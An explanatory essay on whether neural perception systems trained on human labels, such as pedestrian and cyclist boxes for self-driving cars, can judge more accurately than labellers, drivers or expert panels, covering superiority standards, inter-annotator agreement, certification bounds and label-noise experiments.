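# Can perception systems trained on human labels exceed human judgement?

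## What does it mean to learn human categories, and to judge better than a human?

A perception system is software that turns sensor readings, such as camera images, into a description of what is in front of the sensor: a pedestrian, a cyclist, a traffic cone. Most of these systems get their categories from people. For example, a labeller who sees an image of someone wheeling a bicycle along a street draws a box round the person and picks "pedestrian" or "cyclist" from a menu. The box and the category are the label. Engineers train a neural network on millions of these labels until it produces boxes and categories for images no labeller has seen. Whether the network can judge better than people depends on exactly what it copies and which people it is compared with.

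Labellers need written rules even to choose between "pedestrian" and "cyclist", and those rules vary. Under the Waymo rule reprinted in *CorrMem* (2026), someone pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian, and the bicycle is left outside the box. Waymo is the Google sister company that runs driverless taxis. *MicroVision* (2026), a dataset filmed from a bicycle and an e-scooter, labels the pedestrian and the vehicle separately. *Private Docs Introduction*, a customer guide from the labelling company Scale AI, includes another category, "pedestrian with object", which puts the person and the bicycle in a single box.

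Someone waiting at a red light astride a bicycle is hard to label as either a pedestrian or a rider. *Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual rule, which is that a person with one foot on the ground is a pedestrian. The Cityscapes dataset has a different test, which *CorrMem* also reprints. The labeller imagines that the person moves one metre and stops again, and asks whether they would walk that metre. The cyclist at the light would presumably ride, so two sensible rules can give the same photograph opposite labels. Schwirten and colleagues also show photographs in which nobody can tell whether the foot touches the ground. These rules are conventions, and a network trained on one company's labels learns that company's convention along with whatever it learns about how people and bicycles look.

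### Learning from labelled examples

The training method is supervised learning, which *The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026) defines as learning from pairs of an input and a label. In the bicycle case, the input is the image, stored as a grid of numbers, and the label is "pedestrian".

The network itself is a very long formula with adjustable numbers in it, its weights. At the start the weights are more or less random and the output is useless. Given the image, the network computes a probability for each category, say 0.30 for "pedestrian", 0.60 for "cyclist" and 0.10 for "neither". A loss function then condenses the gap between this output and the label into one number. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the labelled category:

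loss = −ln(0.30) ≈ 1.20

A perfect output, with probability 1 on "pedestrian", would have a loss of 0. The next step is gradient descent. For every weight *w*, the computer works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much, and then moves the weight a little way in the direction that lowers it:

new *w* = old *w* − (step size) × (change in loss per unit change in *w*)

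After one such step, the network might give "pedestrian" a probability of 0.32, which lowers the loss to about 1.14. During training, the computer repeats this step an enormous number of times on different images, and the small corrections add up to a network that recognises pedestrians.

The loss compares the output only with the label, not with the street, so if the labeller clicked "cyclist" by accident, the same calculation would adjust the weights towards predicting "cyclist".

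A network could do well on its training images just by storing them. Engineers therefore keep some labelled images out of training and measure how often the network's answers match the labels on those images. The held-out images usually come from the same collection as the training images, so the score is weak evidence of how well the network handles out-of-distribution inputs, meaning kinds of scene that are rare or missing in the collection.

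The Waymo Open Dataset, which the company released for research, has 12.6 million three-dimensional boxes and 11.8 million two-dimensional ones, with pedestrians and cyclists as separate classes. This is only a fraction of what the company trains on. The boxes reflect considerably fewer separate human decisions, because the recordings come in 20-second segments at ten frames a second, so one person who stays in view can account for about 200 boxes.

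### The parts of a driving system

A vehicle's perception system takes readings from cameras, radar, and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and turns them into objects with positions and categories. Prediction then estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, and planning chooses a path for the vehicle. The category matters to these later stages because a person on a bicycle and a person beside one tend to move at different speeds.

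Engineers now build these stages less separately than this description suggests. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo began with many specialised models, including one to detect pedestrians and another to tell when a light turns green, and gradually moved to fewer, larger ones. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi have gone further in that direction. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the current arrangement. One component fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and categories. A second, a model that handles both images and language, deals with rare scenes such as a burning vehicle on the road ahead. Both feed a "world decoder" that predicts what other road users will do and generates the vehicle's own path. A separate onboard layer checks that path before the vehicle follows it.

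Human labels enter a self-driving system mainly at perception. Waymo used a model trained on human-labelled data to draw the bounding boxes in its Motion Dataset of 103,354 segments, so the labellers' conventions also apply to street scenes that no labeller looked at.

Recorded driving supplies the targets for prediction and for much of planning. To train a predictor, engineers can show it a cyclist at one moment and use the cyclist's recorded position some seconds later as the correct answer. This is still supervised learning in form, since, as Rothschild points out, a label need not come from a human labeller. For planning, the training part of Waymo's End-to-End Driving Dataset gives the path the vehicle took over the following five seconds. If a human was driving, a system that learns to reproduce that path still imitates a person, though a driver rather than a labeller. Waymo relied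 heavily on such manual driving in the past, but its autonomous mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage.

Some parts of the system depend on neither. A lidar distance is a physical measurement. Waymo also trains its planner partly by reinforcement learning, in which the planner acts in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties for what it does. People still decide which actions to penalise, but they don't have to demonstrate the right manoeuvre.

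### The labeller, the driver and the panel

"Better than a human" is incomplete unless we specify which human. A driving system could be compared with at least three kinds of people, who work under very different conditions.

Labellers work at a screen and can look again before deciding. Labellers for *BikeActions* (2026), a dataset of cyclists' and pedestrians' movements, stepped through the video frame by frame before choosing "walking", "standing" or "cycling". The instructions in *Mixed Signals* (2025), a lidar dataset, allowed labellers to judge an object's size from points elsewhere in the sequence and to mark an unclear object as "unsure", although another line of the same instructions had them leave unclear objects unlabelled. Other people may also check the labels, as a separate team did for *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018).

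Labelling can be hurried work, however. Financial Express' *Meet Noida's ghost workers training the AI machine* describes a labeller in India who boxes and names company logos in sports footage 2,800 to 3,000 times a day, or about once every ten seconds over an eight-hour shift. At that pace, we should expect random errors, which vary from one occasion to the next, as well as any systematic errors that most labellers share.

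A driver has far less than ten seconds. At 50 kilometres an hour a car covers almost 14 metres a second, and the driver sees the scene once, from one seat, while also steering. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI, for its article *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, that "milliseconds really matter" when an object appears from behind a parked car. A driver also doesn't have to choose from a list of categories. They need to brake in time, and may never settle whether the shape was a pedestrian or a cyclist.

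An expert panel is slower than either. Several qualified people examine the same case, perhaps debate it, and give one verdict. Researchers may then use the panel's verdicts as the reference standard, the answers against which they score everyone else.

A network may be trained to copy a labeller but compared with a driver. Suppose it only reproduces, within a fraction of a second and without tiring, what a labeller would have said after replaying the clip. It then beats the labeller only at speed, but it could still recognise the person with the bicycle sooner and more reliably than most drivers would. The labeller may also have used later frames to settle what an early, blurred frame contained. If the network can give that answer from the early frames alone, it recognises at that moment something the labeller needed the rest of the clip to see. A system that outperforms drivers may therefore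 still be worse than its labellers, and one that falls short of a panel may outperform both drivers and individual labellers.

### Four standards of superiority

Even with the group settled, a machine may beat some of its members and not others. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) distinguishes four standards: weak, medium, strong and super-strong. Let *a* be the correct answer to a question, *m* the machine's answer and *hᵢ* the answer of person *i*, out of *n* people. E is the average over all the questions, and errors are squared, so a large error counts more than several small ones.

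- Weak: the machine's error is no larger than the average person's. E[(*m* − *a*)²] ≤ (1/*n*) Σᵢ E[(*hᵢ* − *a*)²]
- Medium: it is no larger than the error of the averaged answer, which one gets by pooling everybody's answers to each question. E[(*m* − *a*)²] ≤ E[((1/*n*) Σᵢ *hᵢ* − *a*)²]
- Strong: it is no larger than the error of the best single person. E[(*m* − *a*)²] ≤ minᵢ E[(*hᵢ* − *a*)²]
- Super-strong: it is no larger than the error one would get by picking, for every question separately, whichever person came closest. E[(*m* − *a*)²] ≤ E[minᵢ (*hᵢ* − *a*)²]

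Cunningham's super-strong formula takes the minimum of the signed differences (correct answer minus person's answer), which would select the highest answer, but he describes it in words as the smallest error. A tie counts as a pass throughout.

To illustrate the differences, suppose Ana, Ben, Chloe and a machine each use photographs to estimate the distance in metres to four pedestrians.

| | True distance | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Averaged answer | Closest person | Machine |
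| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian 1 | 10 | 10 | 13 | 13 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| Pedestrian 2 | 20 | 21 | 24 | 18 | 21 | 21 | 19 |
| Pedestrian 3 | 30 | 29 | 35 | 35 | 33 | 29 | 33 |
| Pedestrian 4 | 40 | 43 | 40 | 43 | 42 | 40 | 41 |
| Mean squared error | | 2.75 | 12.5 | 11.75 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 3.75 |

The machine misses by 2, 1, 3 and 1 metres, which gives a mean squared error of 3.75. The three people's mean squared errors average 9, so the machine easily passes the weak standard. It narrowly passes the medium standard, which is 4.5. It fails the strong standard because Ana's error is lower, at 2.75. It fails the super-strong standard by a wide margin because Ben was exactly right about the fourth pedestrian, where Ana was 3 metres out. The same results therefore support calling the machine better than humans or worse than a human, depending on the standard.

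Cunningham notes that the medium and strong standards cannot be ranked, because the averaged answer may be better or worse than the best person. In the table, Ana beats the averaged answer. But if two people misjudge every distance by 3 metres, one always too long and the other always too short, their averaged answer is perfect. A machine that is always off by 1 metre beats both of them on every question, so it passes even the super-strong standard but fails the medium one. Any machine that passes the medium standard does pass the weak one, because the averaged answer never has a larger squared error than the average person.

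For a choice such as pedestrian or cyclist, we can score a wrong answer as 1 and a right one as 0, so that the mean score is the error rate. The majority answer, the label that most people would give, then replaces the averaged answer. The guarantee about averages does not hold for the majority answer. If two out of three labellers are wrong about each image, the majority is always wrong, while the average labeller is wrong only two-thirds of the time.

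### The argument for a ceiling

Many people initially think that a system trained on human labels could not meet the more demanding of these standards, however large it is. Cunningham asks whether human performance is a ceiling for a machine that learns to predict what humans would do. The argument for such a ceiling has four premises.

1. In training, only one thing lowers the network's loss, and that is closer agreement with the labels.
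2. The labels record what people judged. No other information about what was really in the street enters the loss.
3. Training produces at most what it rewards, so the best possible result is a network that answers exactly as the people would.
4. A network that answers exactly as the people would is right where they are right and wrong where they are wrong.

The network therefore cannot be more accurate than the people, and since real training is never perfect, it is likely to be somewhat less accurate.

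Cunningham builds a small mathematical model in which a person learns the answers to some questions, extrapolates to the rest, and writes down everything they have observed. If a computer learns from these notes and starts from the same assumptions about the world as the person did, it arrives at the same beliefs and answers every new question exactly as the person would, including the mistakes.

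"The people" in this argument are the labellers, not drivers who had half a second to look. So even if the conclusion is true, it doesn't limit how far a perception system might outperform drivers. The argument also applies only to imitation. The second premise doesn't cover a predictor that learns from where the cyclist actually went, because its target is an event rather than someone's opinion of one.

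## If people define the categories, how could a machine be shown to beat them?

To show that a machine judges better than people, one needs a correct answer that people can get wrong. The distance to a parked car has such an answer, because one can measure it with a tape measure. It is less clear that there is one for whether a comment is offensive, because it isn't obvious what would make a comment offensive if nobody took offence at it. So it matters whether a label's correctness depends on a fact, a rule or people's reactions.

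### Facts, rules and reactions

The philosopher Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" in 1989 for concepts like red. Pettit (2005), in *Response-Dependence Theories*, gives the usual formula: something is red if and only if it would look red under normal conditions. A similar formula seems to fit shape, since square things usually look square too. Crispin Wright, another philosopher, therefore asks whether the judgement of an attentive person with normal sight, looking in good light, makes an object red or detects a colour it already had. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities*, Wright answers that such judgement determines colour but only detects shape. Someone may inspect a surface from every side and judge it square, but if a ruler then shows that the sides are unequal, the judgement was wrong.

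Like shape, the distance to a car and the presence of a tumour do not depend on human judgement. If ten people judge that a car is 40 metres away and a working lidar measures 55, all ten are wrong. A tumour that no radiologist can see on a scan is still a tumour, and a tissue sample can reveal it. In cases like these, a machine can be right when everyone is wrong, and an independent measurement can show that it is.

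People invented the category "school bus with its stop signals on", and traffic law fixes which facts count, such as whether the red lights are flashing. Once the rule is set, whether a bus fits the category is a question of fact. A labeller who sees a single frame taken between two flashes may wrongly choose "signals off", while a machine that has the whole video gets it right. A machine can therefore apply a rule better than the people who wrote it, but it can't discover what the rule should cover. If the law doesn't specify whether an old school bus converted into a camper van still counts as a school bus, the machine has no correct answer to find until a legislator or a court supplies one. Similarly, a machine may be better than people at detecting whether a cyclist waiting at a red light has a foot on the ground, but not at deciding whether that should matter.

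Offensiveness seems more like redness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Sentimentalism* gives being disgusting as a genuine case of response-dependence, and being offensive seems similar. Reactions can still be wrong. Wright counts only judgements made under suitable conditions, and he requires those conditions to be described as something more than "whatever it takes to be right". For offence, the conditions might be that readers speak the language well, know who is addressing whom, and have time to notice sarcasm. A labeller who misses the sarcasm has made a mistake, like someone who judges colours under a yellow street lamp.

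This classification is disputable. A person who thinks a slur is offensive even if its targets have learned to shrug it off is using "offensive" as a moral term, and Wright groups moral values with neither colour nor shape. It is also unclear whose reactions count. For emotions in text, *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) makes the target of prediction relative to the population of labellers, the guideline, the context and the labels available. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) goes further and allows each labeller their own correct answer, which they can still miss when tired or distracted. It also offers a statistical check of whether a task behaves as if it had one shared truth or many individual ones.

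A category that depends on people's judgement can sometimes be redefined so that it can be checked independently. In his letter *AI Versus Human-Level Performance, Part 2*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng describes labellers who check photographs of phones for scratches. They all ignore scratches under 1 millimetre and count those over 3 millimetres, but they disagree about the ones in between. If they agree on a cut-off of 1.5 millimetres, anyone can check their labels with a ruler. Ng recommends agreeing on a standard like this over training a machine to beat inconsistent labellers. A website can similarly replace the category "offensive" with a list of banned words, though the list may no longer match what its users find offensive.

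### Better than a snap judgement

For a response-dependent category, a machine can beat a labeller who rushes through comments, and most individuals who take their time. But it can't beat the considered judgement of the relevant people as a group, because that judgement determines the correct label. On Cunningham's medium standard, where the machine is compared with everyone's pooled answer, the considered pooled answer would have zero error, so the machine could at best tie.

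A spectrometer could identify red more reliably than any person, and Pettit describes a theory that allows for this while people still define the category. "Red" may refer to a physical property, such as a particular profile of reflected light, but it refers to that property because that property makes things look red to us. An instrument could then correct people who are looking in bad light, but it couldn't show that people are wrong about red in the favourable conditions where how things look to them fixes what the word refers to.

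A machine that only matched people's considered judgement would still be useful, because considered judgement takes people a long time. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, from the research organisation Ought, proposes collecting many quick judgements and a few slow ones, then training a system to predict the slow ones, with the quick ones serving as noisy labels. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) reports the experiment, which used about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people. Some participants compared quantities, judging for example whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They gave a probability within 15 seconds, could revise it during the next minute, and then had another three minutes for a final answer. Others judged whether politicians' statements were true, with more time and a search engine.

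The researchers then withheld most of the slow judgements during training. On the quantity questions, the best algorithm predicted people's slow answers with a mean squared error of 0.112, compared with 0.138 for always guessing 50%. On the political statements, the figures were 0.127 and 0.137. The quick judgements helped only a little, so this is weak evidence for the approach. Evans and colleagues admit that their quick and slow judgements were too similar and that they could hardly tell differences between participants from noise. One of the two best algorithms did not use the wording of the question or the identity of the participant, so it could not have handled a question that nobody had answered. Current language models would presumably make much better use of the wording.

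Both tasks also had factual answers. Evans and colleagues point out that the method doesn't need them, because the target is what a person would conclude after reflection. They tried to collect judgements of how useful machine-learning papers were to particular researchers, a task closer to judging offence, but too few volunteers took part.

### Is agreement between labellers a limit?

Many researchers have treated human agreement as a limit on machines, whatever the category. Ngai and Yarowsky make a version of this claim in *Rule Writing or Annotation*. They had seven computer science students mark the basic noun phrases in newspaper sentences and compared the results with an expert reference. The students scored between 83.86 and 92.92 out of 100 on the F-measure, which penalises both missed phrases and wrongly marked ones. Ngai and Yarowsky call each student's score effectively an upper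 bound for any system trained on that student's labels. Their systems did score close to the students whose labels they were trained on, but this doesn't prove that a system can't score higher than the student.

The more common version of the claim is that a machine can't agree with a labeller more often than two labellers agree with each other. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found it in journal articles, university lectures and the slides for a well-known textbook. It is false in practice. They cite Mayla Boguslav and Kevin Cohen, who in 2017 counted 20 systems, in 6 papers, that exceeded the agreement between labellers, on tasks from finding medical terms in clinical notes to detecting deception. Boguslav and Cohen also looked for evidence for the claim, with the help of a professional search service, and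 found none.

A small calculation shows why the claim fails. Suppose two labellers each get 80% of images right on a two-way choice, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, or when both are wrong, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. That makes 68%. The same sum gives a machine's agreement with either labeller:

| | True accuracy | Agreement with a labeller |
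| --- | --- | --- |
| The other labeller | 80% | 68% |
| A good machine | 90% | 74% |
| A perfect machine | 100% | 80% |

The labellers agree with each other less often than they are right, because a mistake by either one can make them disagree. A machine that makes fewer mistakes than a labeller will agree with people more often than they agree with each other. But two labellers who always make the same mistakes agree 100% of the time and may still be only 80% accurate.

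The limit in the table applies to the machine's score. If the reference labels are 80% accurate, a perfect machine scores 80%. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a caller speaking Tamil has finished their turn, estimates that 97.1% of its test labels are correct, and notes that a model scoring much above this would be agreeing with labelling errors. Its best model scores 86.13%, so the labels aren't yet limiting its score.

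Richie and colleagues tested the claim in simulations where two artificial labellers answered with some randomness. A simple model trained on 1,000 of their labels reached an average F-measure of 0.67 against the labellers, who reached 0.58 against each other. When the researchers gave the labellers different thresholds for answering "yes", the model's advantage grew, because it learned a compromise closer to each labeller than they were to one another. The model could do worse than the labellers if the researchers hid information from it that the labellers used. Older systems often lacked such information, which may be one reason people came to believe in the limit. *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026) still describes human labels as a clear upper bound, although its combined labels score perfect agreement by construction.

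Exceeding human agreement doesn't prove superior judgement either. If 80% of readers would call each comment in a set offensive, two random readers will agree 68% of the time, while a machine that always answers "offensive" will agree with a random reader 80% of the time. These are the same numbers as before, but this machine has detected nothing in the comments that the readers missed. Inoshita uses the share of the most common label, here 80%, as the true limit on predicting a random labeller, and treats a system that seems to exceed it as a sign of a bad estimate, leaked test labels or mismatched scoring.

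Recent studies often compare an AI's agreement with a group to people's agreement with each other. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), an AI judge and four people rated the same 168 images. The study measured agreement with kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge scored 0.729 against the majority of the four, higher than any two people scored with each other. Against individuals it scored between 0.532 and 0.581, while pairs of people averaged 0.531. Most of its apparent lead therefore comes from the comparison with a majority, which is easier to match than one person. *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026) warns against treating these two kinds of agreement as equivalent in its ratings of scientific figures. Its AI system came within one point of the average human rating 93.4% of the time, while pairs of people came within one point of each other 71.5%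 of the time.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

We can reverse the calculation in the table and work out accuracy from agreement if we make assumptions about how people make mistakes. *TripScore* (2025), a study of AI travel planning, does this for judgements with three possible answers. It assumes that labellers err independently and that each wrong answer is equally likely. Labellers agreed with each other 71.7% of the time, which implies that a typical labeller is about 83.9% accurate. The model agreed with people 60.3% of the time, which implies an accuracy of 68.9%, so it was still less accurate than the labellers after the correction.

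*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) needs weaker assumptions because it only looks for bounds. It aims to test, without the correct answers, whether a model is more accurate than the average labeller. This corresponds to Cunningham's weak standard.

They begin with an upper bound on the labellers. Two labellers agree at least as often as both are right. If one labeller's being right never makes another less likely to be right, then both are right at least as often as the product of their accuracies. Averaging over all pairs gives

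average labeller's accuracy ≤ √(average agreement between labellers)

In the strict version, the average includes each labeller's perfect agreement with themselves, which loosens the bound. Xu and colleagues also use an approximate version that leaves out these self-comparisons, which makes the bound tighter but not quite guaranteed. For example, if one labeller is always right and another is right half the time on a two-way choice, they agree on half the images. The approximate upper bound is then √0.5 ≈ 0.71, which is below their actual average accuracy of 0.75.

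The lower bound on the model's accuracy is how often it agrees with the labellers' combined answer, usually a majority vote. When the majority is right, the model agrees with it exactly when the model is right too. Xu and colleagues assume that when the majority is wrong, the model is more likely to give the correct answer than to repeat the majority's mistake. Under that assumption, the model can't agree with the majority more often than it is right. If this lower bound is above the upper bound on the labellers' average accuracy, the model is more accurate than the average labeller.

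If five labellers are each 80% accurate and err independently, their majority is right 94.2% of the time, and a machine with 90% accuracy agrees with it 85.4% of the time. That agreement is above the approximate upper bound on the labellers' accuracy (82.5%) but below the strict one (86.3%), so the machine fails the strict test even though it is more accurate than they are. A perfect machine would agree with the majority 94.2% of the time and pass both tests.

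To check the assumptions, Xu and colleagues generated 100 images for each of two tasks, with 20 to 40 coloured shapes in every image. Ten online workers per task picked the most common colour or the most common shape. The researchers knew the correct answers and found that both assumptions and the bounds held. The stronger of their two models passed even the strict test once they combined more than four workers' answers for colour, or more than six for shape.

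They then turned to two language tasks with no answer key. One is to classify the sentiment of a text into two or five categories. The other is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Task | Test examples | Labels per example | Strict bound on labellers | Approximate bound | Best model's agreement with combined label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
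| Sentiment, two categories | 1,821 | 3 | 0.960 | 0.939 | 0.971 |
| Sentiment, five categories | 2,210 | 3 | 0.790 | 0.660 | 0.591 |
| Inference, three categories | 10,000 | 5 | 0.904 | 0.879 | 0.919 |

The best models pass on two-way sentiment and inference, but not on five-way sentiment. Xu and colleagues put their confidence at 0.62 for sentiment and 0.9999 for inference, where the test set is much larger. They computed these figures with the approximate bound, and with the strict bound the same formula gives only about 0.7 for inference. The figures also account for the limited number of test examples, but not for the possibility that an assumption is false.

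Shared errors are the main danger. Suppose a large panel decides whether each of 1,000 images shows a real person. In 700 ordinary images, each labeller has a 90% chance of being right. The other 300 show life-size posters of people, and each labeller has only a 40% chance of noticing. The average labeller is therefore right 75% of the time. Two labellers agree on 73% of the images, which correctly gives an upper bound of about 85% on labeller accuracy. A machine that has learned to give the majority answer every time mistakes every poster for a person, so it is right only 70% of the time. But because it always matches the majority, its supposed lower bound is 100%, and it passes as superhuman despite being less accurate than the average labeller.

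The method can't detect a shared mistake from the labels, because it looks the same as a shared correct answer. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a few known correct answers to check the assumptions. They didn't have any for the language tasks, and it isn't clear what such answers would be for sentiment. If a text is positive because readers take it that way, the result means the models match the common reading better than an individual reader does.

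### What to score against

The reference standard determines which human errors a comparison can reveal. Chew and colleagues split the error in a label into three parts: the difficulty of the example, the labeller's lasting habits, and passing lapses such as tiredness. A vote among labellers cancels many lapses and individual habits because they differ between people, but it doesn't cancel errors from difficulty when a blurred or misleading image pushes everyone towards the same wrong answer.

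| Reference standard | What it can correct | What it can leave in place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person's label | Nothing | Lapses, personal habits and shared mistakes |
| Majority vote | Most lapses and many personal habits | Mistakes that most labellers make |
| Panel that discusses each case | Also mistakes that one member can explain to the others | Mistakes that no member can detect, and deference to a confident member |
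| Independent measurement | Mistakes that everyone makes | Instrument errors, and gaps between the measurement and the category |

When the reference is a single label, "human-level performance" can mean very little. As Ng points out, a human score of 90% may only mean that a second labeller disagreed with the first on one example in ten. We can't tell from that score which of them was right.

People who check labels make mistakes too, and researchers can measure how many by planting examples with known answers. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) did this with a person looking for wrong labels in image collections. This person never rejected a correct label but accepted 29% of the wrong ones, so they probably undercounted the errors. For *TamilEOT*, one listener checked 197 clips, and three of the verdicts turned out to be wrong. All seven original labellers had disagreed with the listener on those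 clips, and a second listen showed that the labellers were right.

A reference also loses its value if the machine has influenced it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) compared GPT-4's labels for a set of quotations with the majority votes of people who worked unaided, and GPT-4 averaged 0.47 on an F-measure that runs from 0 to 1. The models' measured performance rose significantly when people saw a model's suggestions before voting. Using a second model as the reference has a similar problem. Llama's labels scored 0.44 against the unaided people but 0.62 against GPT-4's labels. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two leading models from different companies reached a kappa of 0.60 with each other, while the human readers reached only 0.17. The models may have agreed because they made the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that they were right.

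Some recent methods try to estimate accuracy without a complete set of correct answers. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) estimates the accuracy of several models at once from a few labelled examples, many unlabelled ones and the probabilities the models give. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with questions that no single expert can answer. A heart specialist may not know what a patient has, but can often tell that it isn't heart disease. If experts rule out one randomly chosen wrong option per question, the model's accuracy can be estimated from how often it picks that option. With four options there are three wrong ones, so a model that picks the excluded option 5% of the time must be wrong about 15% of the time. The experts only have to be right about their own fields, but if they share a misconception there,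 the estimate will be wrong.

An independent measurement can show that every human labeller was wrong, provided that it measures the right thing. The labels in ObjectNet, an image collection that *Hard or Mislabeled?* also examined, come from the photographers' own records, so a label can be correct even if nobody can recognise the object in the picture. A biopsy can likewise supply the correct label for a scan. No such measurement exists for whether a comment is offensive. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) scores content-moderation models by how often they choose a label that none of the human labellers chose. Such a label is probably a mistake when the task is to judge offensive comments, but it could be the only correct one for a scan of a tumour that every radiologist missed, and only a biopsy would show that.

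## How can a model be more accurate than its training labels?

When labellers' errors are random, a network trained on their labels can be more accurate than they are, contrary to what the argument for a ceiling assumed. Random errors have no pattern in the input, so the network can't predict from a new image whether a labeller would mislabel it. It can only learn how often people give each label to images of that kind. If it answers with the most frequent label, it can be right nearly every time, even though many of its training labels were wrong.

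### How many labels can be wrong?

Suppose there are *K* categories, and each label has a probability *e* of being wrong. A wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other *K* − 1 categories. Among images of one true category, the labels then have these frequencies:

- correct label: 1 − *e*
- each wrong label: *e* / (*K* − 1)

The correct label is the most frequent if 1 − *e* > *e* / (*K* − 1), which simplifies to

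*e* < (*K* − 1) / *K*

With two categories, the correct label is still the most common one as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. With ten categories and errors spread evenly among the wrong labels, this holds as long as fewer than 90% are wrong. For example, if 80% of the labels for handwritten digits are wrong, 20% of the images of a 7 are still labelled "7", while each of the nine wrong labels appears on only about 8.9% of them (0.8 / 9).

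The negative-logarithm loss pushes a network towards these frequencies. Over many images of a 7, the average is

average loss = −Σₖ *qₖ* ln *pₖ*

where *qₖ* is the frequency of label *k* and *pₖ* is the network's probability for it. This average is lowest when every *pₖ* equals *qₖ*. The best possible network would therefore give "7" a probability of 0.20 and every other digit about 0.089. Engineers normally take the most probable category as the network's answer, so it would answer "7" every time.

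Training that rewards only agreement with the labels can therefore produce a network that is more accurate than the labels. The labels are correct on 20% of these images of a 7, so a network that always recognises a 7 agrees with them 20% of the time. A second labeller who made random errors at the same rate as the first would agree with them only 11% of the time.

*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) proves that the change at the limit is abrupt. In its test on handwritten digits, a small network's accuracy stayed close to its best until about 90% of the labels were wrong, then collapsed. At exactly 90%, all ten labels are equally common, so they contain no information about the digit. Above that, the correct label is the rarest, so a network learns to avoid it. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes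 (2026) made every training label wrong, and their network got only 0.5% of new digits right, far below the 10% expected from guessing.

If every image has one certain correct category, the errors don't have to be spread evenly, as long as the correct label stays the most frequent. Uneven errors are more dangerous when the image leaves the category uncertain. Suppose that 55% of similar blurred figures are pedestrians and 45% are cyclists. If labellers mistake a fifth of the pedestrians for cyclists but never make the opposite mistake, 56% of the labels will be "cyclist", and the network will learn to favour that answer even though pedestrians are more common. Zhu and colleagues show that only evenly spread errors are safe however uncertain the images are.

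For two categories, Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains the same result by comparing whole rules for classifying images. The proof goes back to Dana Angluin and Philip Laird in 1988. A rule disagrees with a label either when the label is right and the rule is wrong, or when the label is wrong and the rule is right. If the rule's true error rate is *R*, then

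disagreement = (1 − *e*)*R* + *e*(1 − *R*) = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*R*

With 40% of the labels wrong, a rule with a true error rate of 5% disagrees with 41% of the labels, and a rule with an error rate of 10% disagrees with 42%. The better rule still disagrees with fewer labels, but the gap has shrunk from five percentage points to one. Detecting a smaller gap reliably takes more examples, and the number needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2*e*)², where *e* is the fraction of labels that are wrong. It is 25 times as high with 40% of the labels wrong as with clean labels, and 2,500 times as high with 49% wrong.

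### A network that beat its teacher

*Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), a paper mainly about eye doctors' diagnoses, begins by testing this idea on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, each with a correct label. With a fixed probability, the researchers replaced each training label with one of the nine other digits, chosen at random. They did this only once, before training, so a 7 labelled "3" kept that label throughout. If they had drawn a new random label every time the network processed an image, the errors would have averaged out over repeated passes.

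Their simple network had two convolutional layers, which slid filters of 5 by 5 pixels across the image to detect local patterns such as strokes. The layers had 16 and 25 output channels, and a pooling step after each layer kept only the strongest response in every 2-by-2 block. A layer of 32 units combined the results, and a final layer gave a probability for each digit. The researchers trained the network on 50,000 images, in batches of 200, and used another 10,000 to choose the step size and the scale of the initial weights. They measured its errors on 10,000 test images.

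| Wrong training labels | Network's test error |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.01% |
| 50% | 2.29% |
| 80% | 8.23% |

When Guan and colleagues trained a network on labels that were 80% wrong, its error rate was only about a tenth of the labels' error rate. As they made more of the labels wrong, the network's error rate eventually rose sharply, as it must near the 90% limit.

This is much more noise than engineers normally face. Roughly 5% of the labels in real datasets are wrong, according to research cited in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026). But the errors in this experiment were random, while real labellers' errors often depend on the image. The experiment shows that label accuracy doesn't always limit a network's accuracy, but not how far a network can outperform any particular group of people.

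Guan and colleagues also estimated how many noisy labels are worth one clean label. They used mutual information, which measures how much a label reduces uncertainty about the correct answer. With ten equally common digits, a label that is always right removes all the uncertainty, which amounts to ln 10 ≈ 2.3 units. For a label that is right 20% of the time, the calculation is

0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.1) + 0.8 × ln(0.0889 / 0.1) ≈ 0.044

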